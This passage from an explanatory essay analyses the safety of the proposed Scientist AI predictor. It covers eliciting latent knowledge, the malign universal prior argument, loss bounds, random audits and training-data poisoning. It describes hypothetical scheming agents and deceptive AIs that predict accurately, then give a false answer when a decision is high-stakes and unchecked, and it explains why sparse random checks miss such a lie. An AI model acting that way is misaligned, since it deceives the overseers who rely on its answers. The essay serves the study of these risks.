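Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model, so it wouldn't inherit these habits. Still, the results show that a model can respond to information about sources without weighing it correctly.

### What "true" might come to mean

A more basic worry is that the variable labeled "X is true" could come to mean "careful people say X". The two meanings agree wherever careful people are right, so most data can't distinguish them. A Predictor that had learned the second meaning would answer the question about the migraine drug with what respected doctors say about it. A manufacturer that won over those doctors would then steer the answer, even if the Predictor modeled every motive correctly, because the Predictor would be calculating the probability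 that careful people say X instead of the probability that X is true.

This is a form of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. An AI system may have knowledge that people can't check, and the problem is how its developers can train it to report that knowledge when they can't tell whether its reports are right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the training labels, and every label is right. The AI could learn to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would conclude, and either would earn a perfect score. The two answers differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that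 gives the engineer's answer an "evaluation simulator". They define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world, so an honest system can still be mistaken.

They prove two results about systems that developers train by scoring answers against an evaluator's best guess.

- **Mistakes during training.** Suppose the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that for some question the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Then every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. The proof covers almost all environments in which the best answers depend on the circumstances and an answer affects nothing but its own score.
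- **Mistakes only outside training.** Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, so that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't say how likely that is.

Both results assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and concern systems that give a single best answer rather than a probability.

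Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. They don't carry over exactly, because the Predictor reports probabilities and its target is the posterior rather than an evaluator's verdict. In theory, its training also singles out one answer, since only the exact posterior achieves a perfect score. But the difficulty remains in the posterior, because if the data fit both meanings of "X is true", which one the posterior favors depends on the prior.

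Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favor the correct meaning of a label, because a label with a hidden second meaning should take more bits to describe. That is plausible for an arbitrary second meaning but less convincing for "careful people say X", because a system that explains human text already contains models of careful people and can refer to them in few bits.

The result about mistakes during training also supports the cautious default for ordinary text. If the people or programs that mark records as facts make predictable mistakes, a Predictor that fits the records well will reproduce those mistakes.

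Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved ELK. The network could hold beliefs that it can't express in language, so no question would reveal them. In his talk, Bengio defended the weaker guarantee that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system whenever it was confident, even though it might leave some of its knowledge unreported. In the worst case he described, it would confirm only what humans would say can be deduced. This is safe only where those humans are right, because an evaluation simulator would repeat their errors with full confidence, including errors about whether an action is dangerous.

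An audience member asked Bengio which part of the program might prove hardest, and he said that the meanings of the hidden variables could drift. He had arguments that this wouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out. He suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. That would catch gross errors but might miss a drift toward what people say, because language models learn from what people say. Bengio and colleagues also propose asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking that the answers are consistent across paraphrases and translations.

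The most informative questions would be ones on which the experts were wrong until a measurement corrected them. Researchers could remove the measurement and everything written after it from the training data, then ask the Predictor both what is true and what the experts of the time would have said. An honest Predictor might share some of the experts' mistakes, since it would have the same evidence. But if its two answers matched even where that evidence was weak, it would probably be interpreting "true" as "what experts say".

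## The malign prior argument: how much weight hypotheses with scheming agents can get

Only the prior can favor an honest hypothesis over a malign one that has fitted all the data so far. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the most general description-length prior may give hypotheses with scheming agents more weight than honest ones, even though a scheme seems to need extra words, which such a prior penalizes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restated the argument and added rough numerical estimates.

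### The universal prior

Christiano's target is Solomonoff's universal prior, in which every computer program is a hypothesis. The data are a string of bits, such as a camera's recording, and a program explains a string *x* if its output begins with *x*. The prior probability of *x* is the total weight of all such programs:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

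Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. The sum is the chance that someone who wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit would get one that prints *x*. (No complete program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one.)

Predicting the next bit means comparing two of these sums. After 0101, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(01010) / (M(01010) + M(01011)). Suppose only two programs fit the bits so far. One is ten bits long and repeats 01 forever, and the other is thirteen bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9.

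Nobody can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general method can identify them all. Running time also doesn't affect a program's weight in the universal prior, so a program that takes a trillion years to print its first bit gets the same weight as an equally short one that prints it immediately.

Short programs can also work in roundabout ways. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program would be to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and use the tenfold spelling only for the command that runs quoted text as code. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

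The same could happen to a program that predicts what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Describing the Earth particle by particle takes an enormous number of bits, while the laws of physics and a simple starting state may take only a few hundred, so the universe could take fewer bits to describe than the Earth. A program that simulates the universe would also have to specify where in it to find the person. The program could instead simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print whatever they predict. If this is the shortest program, those inhabitants choose the predictions.

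### From a short program to a scheming agent

The argument starts with an estimate of how few bits it might take to specify a universe. For the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows one simple rule, Xu found programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different programming languages, and a friend told him that the 6-byte one contains only about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 to specify which cell to read and how often. This gives a total of about 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain far more information, at least a million bytes.

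The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, and the least well supported of these figures. A pattern of ten cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, but intelligent life requires much more than endless growth.

If a universe allows evolution, agents with preferences will probably appear somewhere in it. Christiano expects them to spread until they control most of it. This takes more running time, which the universal prior doesn't count, but not a longer program.

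The argument also requires some of these agents to want influence over other universes. Suppose a civilization discovers that a very short program could generate its entire physics. Its members can infer that a program containing them has a large weight in the universal prior, so their behavior affects what that prior predicts. If people in another universe use the prior to make an important decision, the civilization could influence that decision, for example by getting those people to build a machine that serves its aims. The civilization would first have to predict accurately for a long time, because one wrong bit removes a program from the sum.

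Most civilizations might have no interest in doing this, but Christiano argues that if only one in a thousand tried, the malign hypothesis would lose about ten bits, which is little compared with the other quantities involved. The project would also take a vast amount of computation, which the agents could use for things they value more. Xu replies that most of this computation only has to be done once and can serve many targets.

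Another objection is that civilizations with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu thinks the simplest universe would usually dominate, because a hypothesis's weight falls steeply with its length. If a hundred civilizations did have equal influence, each could act with 1% probability, so that they rarely interfered with one another. These replies are speculative, but the argument only needs them to hold for some simple universes.

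### Can the agents control the output?

Michael Cohen, later a co-author of the 2025 Scientist AI paper, objected that the agents couldn't control what their program prints. One part of the program runs the universe and another determines what gets printed. The inhabitants can study the first part by doing physics, but nothing in their universe gives them evidence about the second. For every program that prints 1 when a certain cell is on, there is an equally short one that prints 0 when that cell is on. In Cohen's example, a small machine has 80 printing instructions, each of which could be "print 0", "print 1" or "do nothing". That allows 3⁸⁰ printing rules, and choosing one of them takes about 127 bits.

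He also thought a civilization that suspected it was generating someone's predictions would have good reason to change nothing, because its output must have matched the data so far and a deliberate error might end the simulation.

Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know which program they are in. The same universe appears in many programs with different printing rules. If the agents write a message that suits one rule, it comes out correctly in the programs that use that rule and as nonsense in the others, which the data then rule out. Uncertainty about whether to swap 0 and 1 carries a one-bit penalty, but the honest hypothesis has the same penalty because it also has to specify how a camera's signal becomes a string.

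The agents can also write the same message in many places, such as record-breaking particle collisions or star-sized clumps of matter. The honest program has to find one camera on one planet, and nobody designed that camera to be easy for a short program to find. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ printing rules reads a given camera, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the most energetic events in the universe. A lie also wouldn't end anyone's world, because in his account people reason about the universal prior without running all its programs.

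This seems to answer the objection about hidden printing rules, but timing is also a problem. The simplest printing rules start at the beginning of the universe, so they would print a lot of wrong data before any agents existed to intervene. The honest program has a similar problem, because it must wait billions of years for someone to build the camera. A printing rule could specify a late start time, since some enormous numbers are short to write down, or it could wait for a marker pattern that would never occur naturally.

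### Counting the bits

Whether the agents would outweigh the honest explanation depends on the total lengths. The numbers below are invented. The data are the records the doctor's system uses to answer her question about the migraine drug.

| What the program has to specify | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the agents' universe | none | 200 bits |
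| Where in that universe the agents write their output | none | 40 bits |
| That the agents attempt this (a chance of one in a million) | none | 20 bits |
| Laws and starting state of our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which data in our universe to predict | 300 bits | 10 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 670 bits |

Our universe appears in both columns because the agents divide their output among all the universes they want to influence, and ours gets only a small share. The largest difference is in the last row. The honest program has to locate the doctor's data among all the places in the universe where it could read bits, but the agents only consider places where someone is about to make an important decision. If our universe has about a thousand of those, choosing one takes ten bits. The program containing the agents has no list of important decisions, because the agents work out which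 ones are important while it runs.

In this example, the malign hypothesis is 30 bits shorter and has about a billion times more weight. But if the honest program needed 250 bits instead of 300 to find the data, it would be 20 bits shorter than the malign one and have about a million times more weight. The honest hypothesis would also win if the agents wanted to influence a thousand trillion decisions rather than a thousand, because choosing one would then take 50 bits and bring the malign total to 710. This makes routine questions safer than a unique, momentous one.

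The 400 bits for our universe cancel out, which leaves the bits needed to specify the agents, here 260, to compare with the bits they save by considering only important decisions, here 290. Xu expects the agents to save more by also ignoring people whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe little weight. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together would save 30 to 40 bits. Nobody knows the large entries in the table to anything like that precision, so the argument shows that a malign majority is possible, but not that it is likely.

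### Why the honest hypothesis pays so much

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says he originally rejected the argument because the agents, like the honest hypothesis, have to specify a planet. After discussions with other researchers, he concluded that the agents can do this with a shorter description. Under the universal prior, the data need not come from an observer. They could be bits read from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs a longer description to specify that they come from a sensor connected to something that makes predictions. Anyone using the prior already knows this. The agents can specify it with almost no added length, because they only care about decision-makers.

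In a version of the argument that the researcher Wei Dai had given Wyeth, the agents gain their advantage by making many copies of our planet. Suppose their universe has the same physics as ours but a different starting state, and they build a trillion physical replicas of our planet. If the two starting states are equally simple and each replica is as easy to locate as the original, each replica has about the same weight as the real planet, so together the replicas far outweigh it. Wyeth points out that the malign hypothesis must also specify when the agents will intervene, which makes it longer.

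He compares the whole argument to a proof of God which says that it would be surprising to find yourself a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. At first he thought a sound method of reasoning would rule this out. He now thinks the universal prior gives such arguments more weight than people should, because it assigns a low probability to the existence of an observer.

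Even so, Wyeth doubts that the agents would succeed. For that to happen, their universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of spare computing power. Its inhabitants have to care strongly about other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake, and may have to coordinate with rival civilizations that they can't easily predict. Our universe has to be computable, and preferably simple. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure the question matters for AI safety.

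His diagnosis is useful for the Scientist AI even if he is right about that. The universal prior predicts a bare string of bits, but the Scientist AI would predict records such as "on 3 March, the manufacturer's representative said that the drug works". The source and date already specify which data the system has to explain. If the last row of the table adds no bits to either hypothesis, the totals are 400 bits for the honest one and 660 for the malign one. This only helps if the system's hypotheses are about the people and events described in the records, rather than about the text as a string of symbols.

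### A rival without a schemer

Cohen had another objection, which also concerns the last row. If considering only important data saves bits, a program could do this directly, without any agents. Its instructions would amount to "predict a stream of data that someone is using to make an important decision, and give simpler streams more weight". It would save the same number of bits and contain no agents that could turn against the user.

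Cohen estimated that this instruction would take about 30 bits. He estimated 96 bits for the agents: 18 for them to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started before they were ready, 40 for them to guess the printing rule correctly, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data and 5 for them to eventually lie. He later lowered the 40 to 25, which reduces the total to 81 bits and still gives the direct instruction about two quadrillion times more weight.

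Christiano thought it extremely likely that the comparison would favor the agents. He argued that the direct program has to define an important decision, and that this definition includes the universal prior itself, which is hard to describe concisely from within. The agents can evolve from simple physics and then work out what matters, and their program only has to recognize whatever pattern they find easiest to produce. Cohen replied that agents would run into much the same difficulty. They didn't settle the question, and it is hard to see how anyone could without writing the programs.

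### Agents that cannot compute the prior

It is also puzzling how the agents could search other universes for people who use the universal prior, as the argument supposes. The agents live inside a program, and no program can calculate the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly.

If people in the other universe used a computable approximation instead, it might run the agents' own program as one of its hypotheses. To simulate the approximation, the agents would then have to simulate themselves, and because the simulation would run more slowly than they do, it would never catch up with the present. A sensible approximation would also avoid programs that simulate billions of years of history before printing anything. The agents might therefore be unable to predict any prior that they can influence.

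Defenders of the argument reply that the agents don't need an exact simulation, just as an adviser can guess what will persuade a minister without building a copy of the government. The agents could simulate the other universe up to the moment before someone first consults the prior, and write down the data that person will use. Later data might depend on answers that the agents can't compute. They could then guess, which would halve their hypothesis's weight for each bit of the answer. Every other program would lose weight in the same proportion, because none of them could predict the answers better than chance.

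These replies make some influence plausible, but they don't establish how much. Christiano accepted that good predictions might sometimes require an exact simulation of history, and that this could take so many resources that the universal prior would be harmless once updated on real data.

Someone can accept the whole argument and still think it has little practical importance. The danger would be greatest for the first person in a universe to get access to the exact universal prior and use it for a momentous decision, because the agents could single out that decision with very few bits, but nobody has such access. A neural network can't run a simulated universe for billions of years, so it can't receive messages from the inhabitants. It might still give some weight to such agents after reasoning about them in general terms, as people do when they discuss the argument.

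In the comments on Xu's post, one defender of the argument agreed that the universal prior's malignity is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. The problem arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses, and the commenter thought designers should avoid that situation anyway.

### The choice of programming language

A standard theorem limits how much a program's length can differ between any two languages to a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other. But that number can be large. The shortest and longest Game of Life programs that Xu lists differ by 92 bytes, or 736 bits, using his friend's figure of 4 bytes for the shortest. In the table, a difference of 30 bits decided which hypothesis won. Whether the universal prior is malign could therefore depend on the language.

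The agents can exploit this by targeting people who use a language in which the agents' universe has a short description. Xu suggests preventing this by making the choice of language depend on precise historical details. The agents would then have to simulate our history very accurately to find out which language we use, and might decide that we aren't worth the effort. He warns that some universes may have enough computing power to run the simulation anyway, and that civilizations favored by different languages might cooperate.

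Bengio and colleagues left open which language the Scientist AI's theories should use. The malign prior argument is a reason for them to treat that choice as a safety decision, although a language for describing causes in our world would differ greatly from one that can express every possible program.

### Does a hidden agenda cost ten bits?

Bengio and colleagues argue that ten extra bits make a theory with a hidden agenda 1,024 times less probable. This is correct when someone adds the agenda to an existing theory. Suppose that under the honest theory, the migraine drug has no effect, and the malign version adds "but when a regulator asks, predict that it works". Defining the regulator's question and the false answer could easily take 30 bits, which would make the malign version a billion times less probable, so ten bits is a cautious figure for this kind of agenda.

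But a malign hypothesis can be a different program from the honest one, rather than the same program with an agenda added. In the table's toy numbers, it is shorter in total, even counting the 20 bits for the chance that its agents attempt their scheme. Xu considers the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be more complicated than one that doesn't. He replies that the scheme isn't written into the program. The program only has to produce agents who want influence, because such agents have a reason to predict well and then deceive.

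This exception is probably a remote possibility for any near-term Scientist AI. Its theories would describe causes in our world, and its network couldn't work out what evolves in an unfamiliar universe over billions of years. Designers could also penalize theories that need that much computation.

A more ordinary exception arises because much of the data is about people. An honest account of the forum posts may already include the manufacturer, its wish to sell and a general rule for how agents plan. A malign version can reuse all of this and add only that the manufacturer chooses the system's predictions. If the honest account contains about a thousand agents, naming one takes about 10 bits. Saying that this agent chooses the predictions might take another 15. The malign version is still longer, so the comparison that Bengio and colleagues make correctly favors the honest account. The extra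 25 bits make the malign version about 34 million times less probable.

But there is a version like this for each of the thousand agents, and together they are only about 33,000 times less probable than the honest account. Having to name an agent makes each version less probable, but adding up the versions for all the agents cancels this out. Describing each agent's aims doesn't lower the probability further, because the honest account has to describe them too. Together, these versions could shift the answer about the drug by at most 0.003 percentage points, and less if the agents want different answers. That is negligible for the doctor, but it could matter to someone asking about a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million.

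The weight could also grow if some of these agents produce data that the system has to predict. Suppose the manufacturer secretly runs the patient forum. Then "the manufacturer chooses the next post" is true, and a hypothesis that includes it will predict the posts better than one that doesn't. The system should give that hypothesis more weight, but it must not infer that the manufacturer also chooses the answer about the drug. Adding that second claim to a hypothesis that already includes the first might take only a few more bits.

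## Predicting well until a decision matters: what learning guarantees rule out

A malign hypothesis can keep its weight only by predicting the data about as well as benign hypotheses do. Theorems about averaging over hypotheses limit how much more total error the average can make than the true hypothesis over many predictions. One false answer to a regulator may be a tiny part of that total, so the theorems don't show that enough data would make malign hypotheses harmless.

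### A limit on total error

Statisticians call a weighted average of hypotheses a Bayesian mixture. They often score forecasts by log loss, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If the forecast gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the loss is one bit, and if it gave one chance in 1,024, the loss is ten bits.

Suppose a hypothesis *h* has prior weight *w*. The mixture's probability for the whole data *x* is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, so it is at least as large as the term for *h*. Taking the log of one over each side then gives the limit:

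P(*x*) ≥ *w* × P_*h*(*x*)

log₂(1/P(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/P_*h*(*x*)) + log₂(1/*w*)

The loss on the whole data is the sum of the losses on the individual predictions. However much data there is, the mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than *h* in total, where *w* is the prior weight of *h*. In the first example about the migraine drug, the paid-posts hypothesis had a prior of 1/9. If the manufacturer did pay for the posts, a system that started with that prior will lose at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits more than one that knew from the start.

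The limit applies to every hypothesis in the mixture, but it is most useful when one of them is true. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses the limit to show that, in that case, the mixture's probabilities converge rapidly to the true ones.

Under the universal prior, a program of *k* bits has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so the total excess is at most *k* bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's version of the result, which covers data from any source that a program could describe, including random sources. His predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. If the data involve no randomness, at almost every step *t* the predictor gives less than a 1/*t* chance to anything other than the symbol that comes next. The exceptions become an ever smaller fraction of the steps, but the theorem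 doesn't identify them.

### The objection from plentiful data

The forum user johnswentworth used these results against the malign prior argument in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. In that post, Xu had conceded that the agents can't predict well in every possible world, but argued that they could specialize in the worlds they want to influence. The reviewer replied that with enough data, no program can out-predict the mixture in any world that a program could generate. Agents who skew their predictions to serve another aim will therefore predict worse than an honest program and lose weight in the mixture, whichever worlds they specialize in. The remedy would be to give the system plenty of data before asking it anything important, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

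The review itself pointed out that the guarantee may not cover a world that reacts to the predictor's answers. The guarantee requires that a program could have generated the data, and no program can calculate the universal prior. Someone with a copy of the predictor could even make every forecast wrong by choosing a different outcome each time. The review concluded that malign hypotheses are a threat only in worlds that contain such predictors or react to them, and that a good general way of handling those worlds would probably remove the threat.

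Bengio and colleagues avoid the most direct form of this problem by excluding hypotheses in which the Predictor's released answers cause its training data. But published answers could still become training data for a later version.

A defender of the malign prior argument replied that malign hypotheses can do harm even if the world doesn't react to the predictor. This can happen if people never learn the right answer to some important questions and the agents in those hypotheses can recognize those questions. The agents could then predict honestly on all other questions and lose nothing. The defender agreed that malign hypotheses wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from their mistakes.

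In response, johnswentworth agreed that feedback was a better way to frame the problem, and added that feedback is valuable mainly for the information it provides. If people can tell which answers are right for some class of questions, they can put such questions in the training data before relying on the system. If they can't, and the agents can recognize that class, no suitable training data exist.

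### One false answer after years of accuracy

Feedback that arrives after the decision may also be too late. Suppose a malign hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of the true one, perhaps for the reasons Christiano gave. If the two make identical predictions for ten years, each new record multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio stays at 1,024 to 1. If no other hypothesis has survived, the malign one then has 99.9% of the weight.

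A regulator now asks whether the migraine drug will damage patients' livers. The true hypothesis gives this a 99% chance and the malign one gives it 1%. The system's answer is:

(1 × 0.99 + 1,024 × 0.01) / 1,025 = 0.011

The regulator sees a risk of 1.1% and approves the drug, which then causes the damage. This outcome raises the odds of the true hypothesis against the malign one by a factor of 99, but the malign hypothesis started out 1,024 times more probable, so it still has 91% of the weight. Suppose the manufacturer then submits two more equally harmful drugs, and the system updates after each outcome.

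| Drug | System's probability of liver damage | Excess loss | Weight of the malign hypothesis after the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 6.5 bits | 91% |
| Second | 9.6% | 3.4 bits | 9% |
| Third | 90% | 0.1 bits | 0.1% |

The excess loss adds up to 10 bits, which is the limit for a true hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,025. If the malign hypothesis had given liver damage zero probability, the system would have reported a 0.1% chance of damage for the first drug. When the damage appeared, that one error would have added 10 bits of excess loss, and the malign hypothesis would have lost all its weight. The agents can therefore get the system to give one extremely confident false answer or a few less confident ones, but they can't keep misleading a system that learns the outcomes.

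The ten accurate years did not reduce this limit. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies the errors a predictor has yet to make after seeing some data. These errors depend on how well the mixture, given that data, already matches the true source. In the example, the true hypothesis has a weight of only 1/1,025, so the remaining limit is still 10 bits.

Results about decisions have the same gap. Marcus Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, considered a predictor that chooses actions and suffers losses from them. If someone who knew the true probabilities would suffer a limited total loss, so will a predictor that uses the mixture. If that person's total loss grows without limit, the ratio between the two totals approaches one. But these results assume a maximum size for any single loss. If approving a harmful drug is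 a million times worse than a routine mistake, the maximum has to be that large, and the limit on the total loss rises with it.

### Training on a fixed dataset

In the table, the system learned what the first drug did before it answered about the second. The Scientist AI wouldn't do this automatically. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, so outcomes that people observe after the system's release can affect its training only in a later run. Until then, the malign hypothesis stays at 99.9%. If regulators ask about 200 equally harmful drugs between two runs, the system answers 1.1% all 200 times. The total excess loss is 1,300 bits, which is 130 times the limit for a system that updates after every outcome.

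Users could reduce the delay by including new outcomes in their questions, since the Predictor is supposed to treat a question's context as given. If a regulator's question mentions the damage from the first drug, the answer about the second drug should rise to 9.6%. The design allows new documents to enter this way after contextualization, but someone has to notice the damage and supply the record.

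A larger dataset helps only if it covers matters on which the hypotheses disagree. Bengio and colleagues require the dataset, as it grows, to become as informative about the true causes as all observable facts together, which is demanding. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a harmful posterior. Even a dataset that met both conditions could not separate two hypotheses that agree about everything observable, so the ratio of their weights would stay the same as in the prior.

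### Questions whose answers nobody observes

Bengio and colleagues count a statement as observable if someone might observe it directly, or if its truth follows from things people might observe. People's intentions, thoughts and beliefs are unobservable, and in general people can only estimate their probability. The paper's result on generalization covers observable statements whose truth follows from the data. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor should classify these as true or false about as well as an ideal posterior would. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most statements are not of this kind.

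It offers a different guarantee for the rest. Nobody can observe whether the manufacturer meant to mislead patients. But "given the data, the probability that it meant to mislead them is below 2%" is a mathematical claim about the posterior, so it is either true or false. With enough computing power, the Predictor should get such claims right.

That makes the Predictor accurate about the posterior, which may be wrong about the manufacturer. Suppose a malign hypothesis with 99.9% of the weight gives bad intentions a 1% chance, while the true hypothesis gives them 99%. The posterior probability is then 1.1%, so a perfect Predictor will correctly confirm that it is below 2%.

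Other facts are observable in principle, but nobody ever observes them. This is a particular problem for the guardrail, which decides whether to release an answer by comparing the probability of harm if the system releases it with the probability if the system withholds it. The system can do only one of these, so if it withholds the answer, nobody learns what releasing it would have done. If it releases the answer and harm follows, people see the harm but can't be sure that withholding the answer would have prevented it.

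| Question | What people can observe |
|---|---|
| Will the next independent trial find a benefit? | The result, perhaps within a year |
| Did the manufacturer mean to mislead patients? | Emails and payments, but not the intention |
| Would releasing this answer make serious harm more likely? | What follows the choice actually made, but not the alternative |
| Will the drug shorten lives over forty years? | The result, long after the decision |

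The loss limit gives the most protection on the first question and much less on the other three, which are closer to what a safety check has to test.

Past data still provide some protection on these questions. Intentions affect what people do, so a hypothesis that misrepresents the manufacturer's intentions may also mispredict its emails. Bengio and colleagues also require that the same causes operate in the future as in the past. If a hypothesis attributes liver damage to a chemical reaction, it has to use the same reaction to explain injuries from older drugs. A false account of harm would often conflict with records of those injuries.

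This requirement excludes a law of nature that changes on the day the regulator asks, but it doesn't clearly exclude an agent that behaves differently because its situation has changed. An agent can follow the same rule, "predict accurately unless a false answer would get the drug approved", for ten years and give its first false answer on the last day.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons not to fear a posterior dominated by an explanation with a hidden malicious agent. People could discover the agent by asking the system to explain the data, and the system would become more cautious because it would predict harm from the agent. The second reason holds for the paid-posts hypothesis, which predicts the effects of the manufacturer's actions, but not for a malign hypothesis whose agent wants a reassuring answer, because that hypothesis assigns harm a low probability. Asking for explanations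 may help, but the system would judge each explanation using the same posterior.

### Recognizing the right moment

In Xu's version of the argument, the agents work out for themselves when to give a false answer. They need to recognize that an answer matters and that nobody will check it in time.

Questions to the Scientist AI would contain clues about whether they come from the training data and how much their answers matter. Records of what people said are dated, so a question about a later event is probably not part of the training data. The guardrail's questions would be about what would happen if the system released a particular answer, which few ordinary records discuss. The subject also gives a clue, since a question about approving a drug is obviously more important than one about tomorrow's rain. The Predictor's lack of memory doesn't remove these clues, because they are in the question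 itself.

The training process has to include safety questions of this kind, but including them doesn't remove the guardrail's clue. Nobody has observed the outcomes of hypothetical harms, so training can only bring the Predictor's answers closer to those of the posterior, which may itself contain a malign hypothesis.

An agent also needs some ability to recognize when to give a false answer, and a coarse model of a manufacturer would lack that ability. Agents that judge badly will give false answers to questions that people do check, and their hypotheses will lose weight. The surviving hypotheses will tend to contain agents that are either honest or good at telling which questions people will check.

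### Would random checks help?

Designers could try to make the important questions harder to recognize by mixing them with routine ones. If agents can't tell the two apart, and one question in a thousand is important, a single false answer placed at random has only a 0.1% chance of landing on an important one. But agents that can tell them apart will answer the routine questions honestly and lie only on the important ones, and it is hard to make the questions look alike. Old drug approvals with known outcomes would be natural decoys, but the drug names and the state of medical knowledge would reveal their age.

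A better method is to choose the checks after the system has answered. Suppose regulators collect answers to 1,000 similar questions, then draw 100 at random and test those by experiment before acting on any of the 1,000. The agents can't know which answers will be tested. If they falsify one answer, it goes untested 90% of the time. If they falsify ten, all ten go untested about 35% of the time, and if they falsify fifty, the chance that all fifty go untested is below 1%.

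Random checks are therefore likely to catch widespread false answers, but not a single decisive one. This suits the harms that Bengio and colleagues set out to prevent, which require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot severely damages the mental health of 100 users, which takes about 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If people could reliably check a random 1% of those 10,000 judgments, the chance of missing every error would be less than one in 10⁴³. Their safety argument does not cover harms that need only one wrong answer.

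Checks also require some way to find the right answer, and no experiment can reveal an intention directly. For the guardrail's questions, designers could release some answers and withhold others at random, as in a drug trial, then compare how often harm follows. This would measure the average effect of releasing an answer, even though nobody can observe the effect in a single case. But this trial would be acceptable only for answers that couldn't do much damage, and agents that recognized those answers as low-stakes would have no reason to lie about them.

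## Adversaries in our own world: AI-written data and doubts about being simulated

The malign prior argument depends on agents in other universes who care about predictions in ours. Agents in our own world may also want to influence a predictor's answers, and some certainly exist. A drug manufacturer, for example, has an obvious reason to want AI systems to recommend its drugs. So even if the universal prior is harmless, several versions of the worry remain, some much more speculative than others.

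### People who write for AI systems

Suppose the manufacturer writes forum posts that hardly any patients will read, because it expects AI developers to collect them as training data. Contextualization gives some protection, since the system would record only that someone made these claims. But Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out attacks on the training data as a whole or on the program that separates facts from statements, and that later evidence can't correct that program's mistakes.

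Accurate records can mislead too. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a trial finds a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The manufacturer runs 40 trials of a useless drug, four of them find a benefit by chance, and it publishes only those four. A system that ignores the possibility of unpublished trials would multiply the odds that the drug works by eight for each published trial, or 4,096 in total, which turns a 50% chance into 99.98%. If it allowed for unpublished trials, it would learn much less from the four, since a company that runs enough trials can get four good results for any drug.

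The 2026 design can represent this kind of concealment, because withholding a trial is an event like any other. Tampering with data collection is harder to represent. The formal model has variables that indicate which records end up in the dataset, but nothing in its causal structure determines their values, so a hypothesis can't easily explain why one record is there and another is missing.

Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to make the finished system cause a particular effect. They think selecting such data would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they don't analyze deliberate attempts. Controlling the system's answers in general does seem difficult, but the claim is less convincing for a question about one obscure drug, where a few dozen documents may be all the evidence.

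Tice and colleagues added artificial documents about AI to a model's training text and found that even a small share of planted text can matter. But their good examples had a much larger effect than their bad ones, so the study doesn't show that hostile planting is equally easy. Attackers could also plant one consistent falsehood, since Krestnikov's networks filtered out only scattered mistakes. None of these networks had source labels, so the experiments don't show how much contextualization would help.

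### Text by misaligned AIs

The author of a manipulative text could also be an AI. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a language model that only predicts text and has no goals of its own. What it writes next depends on who it infers wrote the prompt. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it by naming "an AI writer" as the author. (Its later training may have biased it toward this answer.)

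That guess was correct and harmless. But someone might give a much better predictor the title page of a complete solution to AI alignment, dated next year, and ask for the rest. Human researchers probably won't finish a solution by then. A powerful AI might appear to have finished one, and a deceptive AI might publish a false solution to manipulate readers. If such a document would most likely come from a deceptive AI, the most accurate continuation is manipulative.

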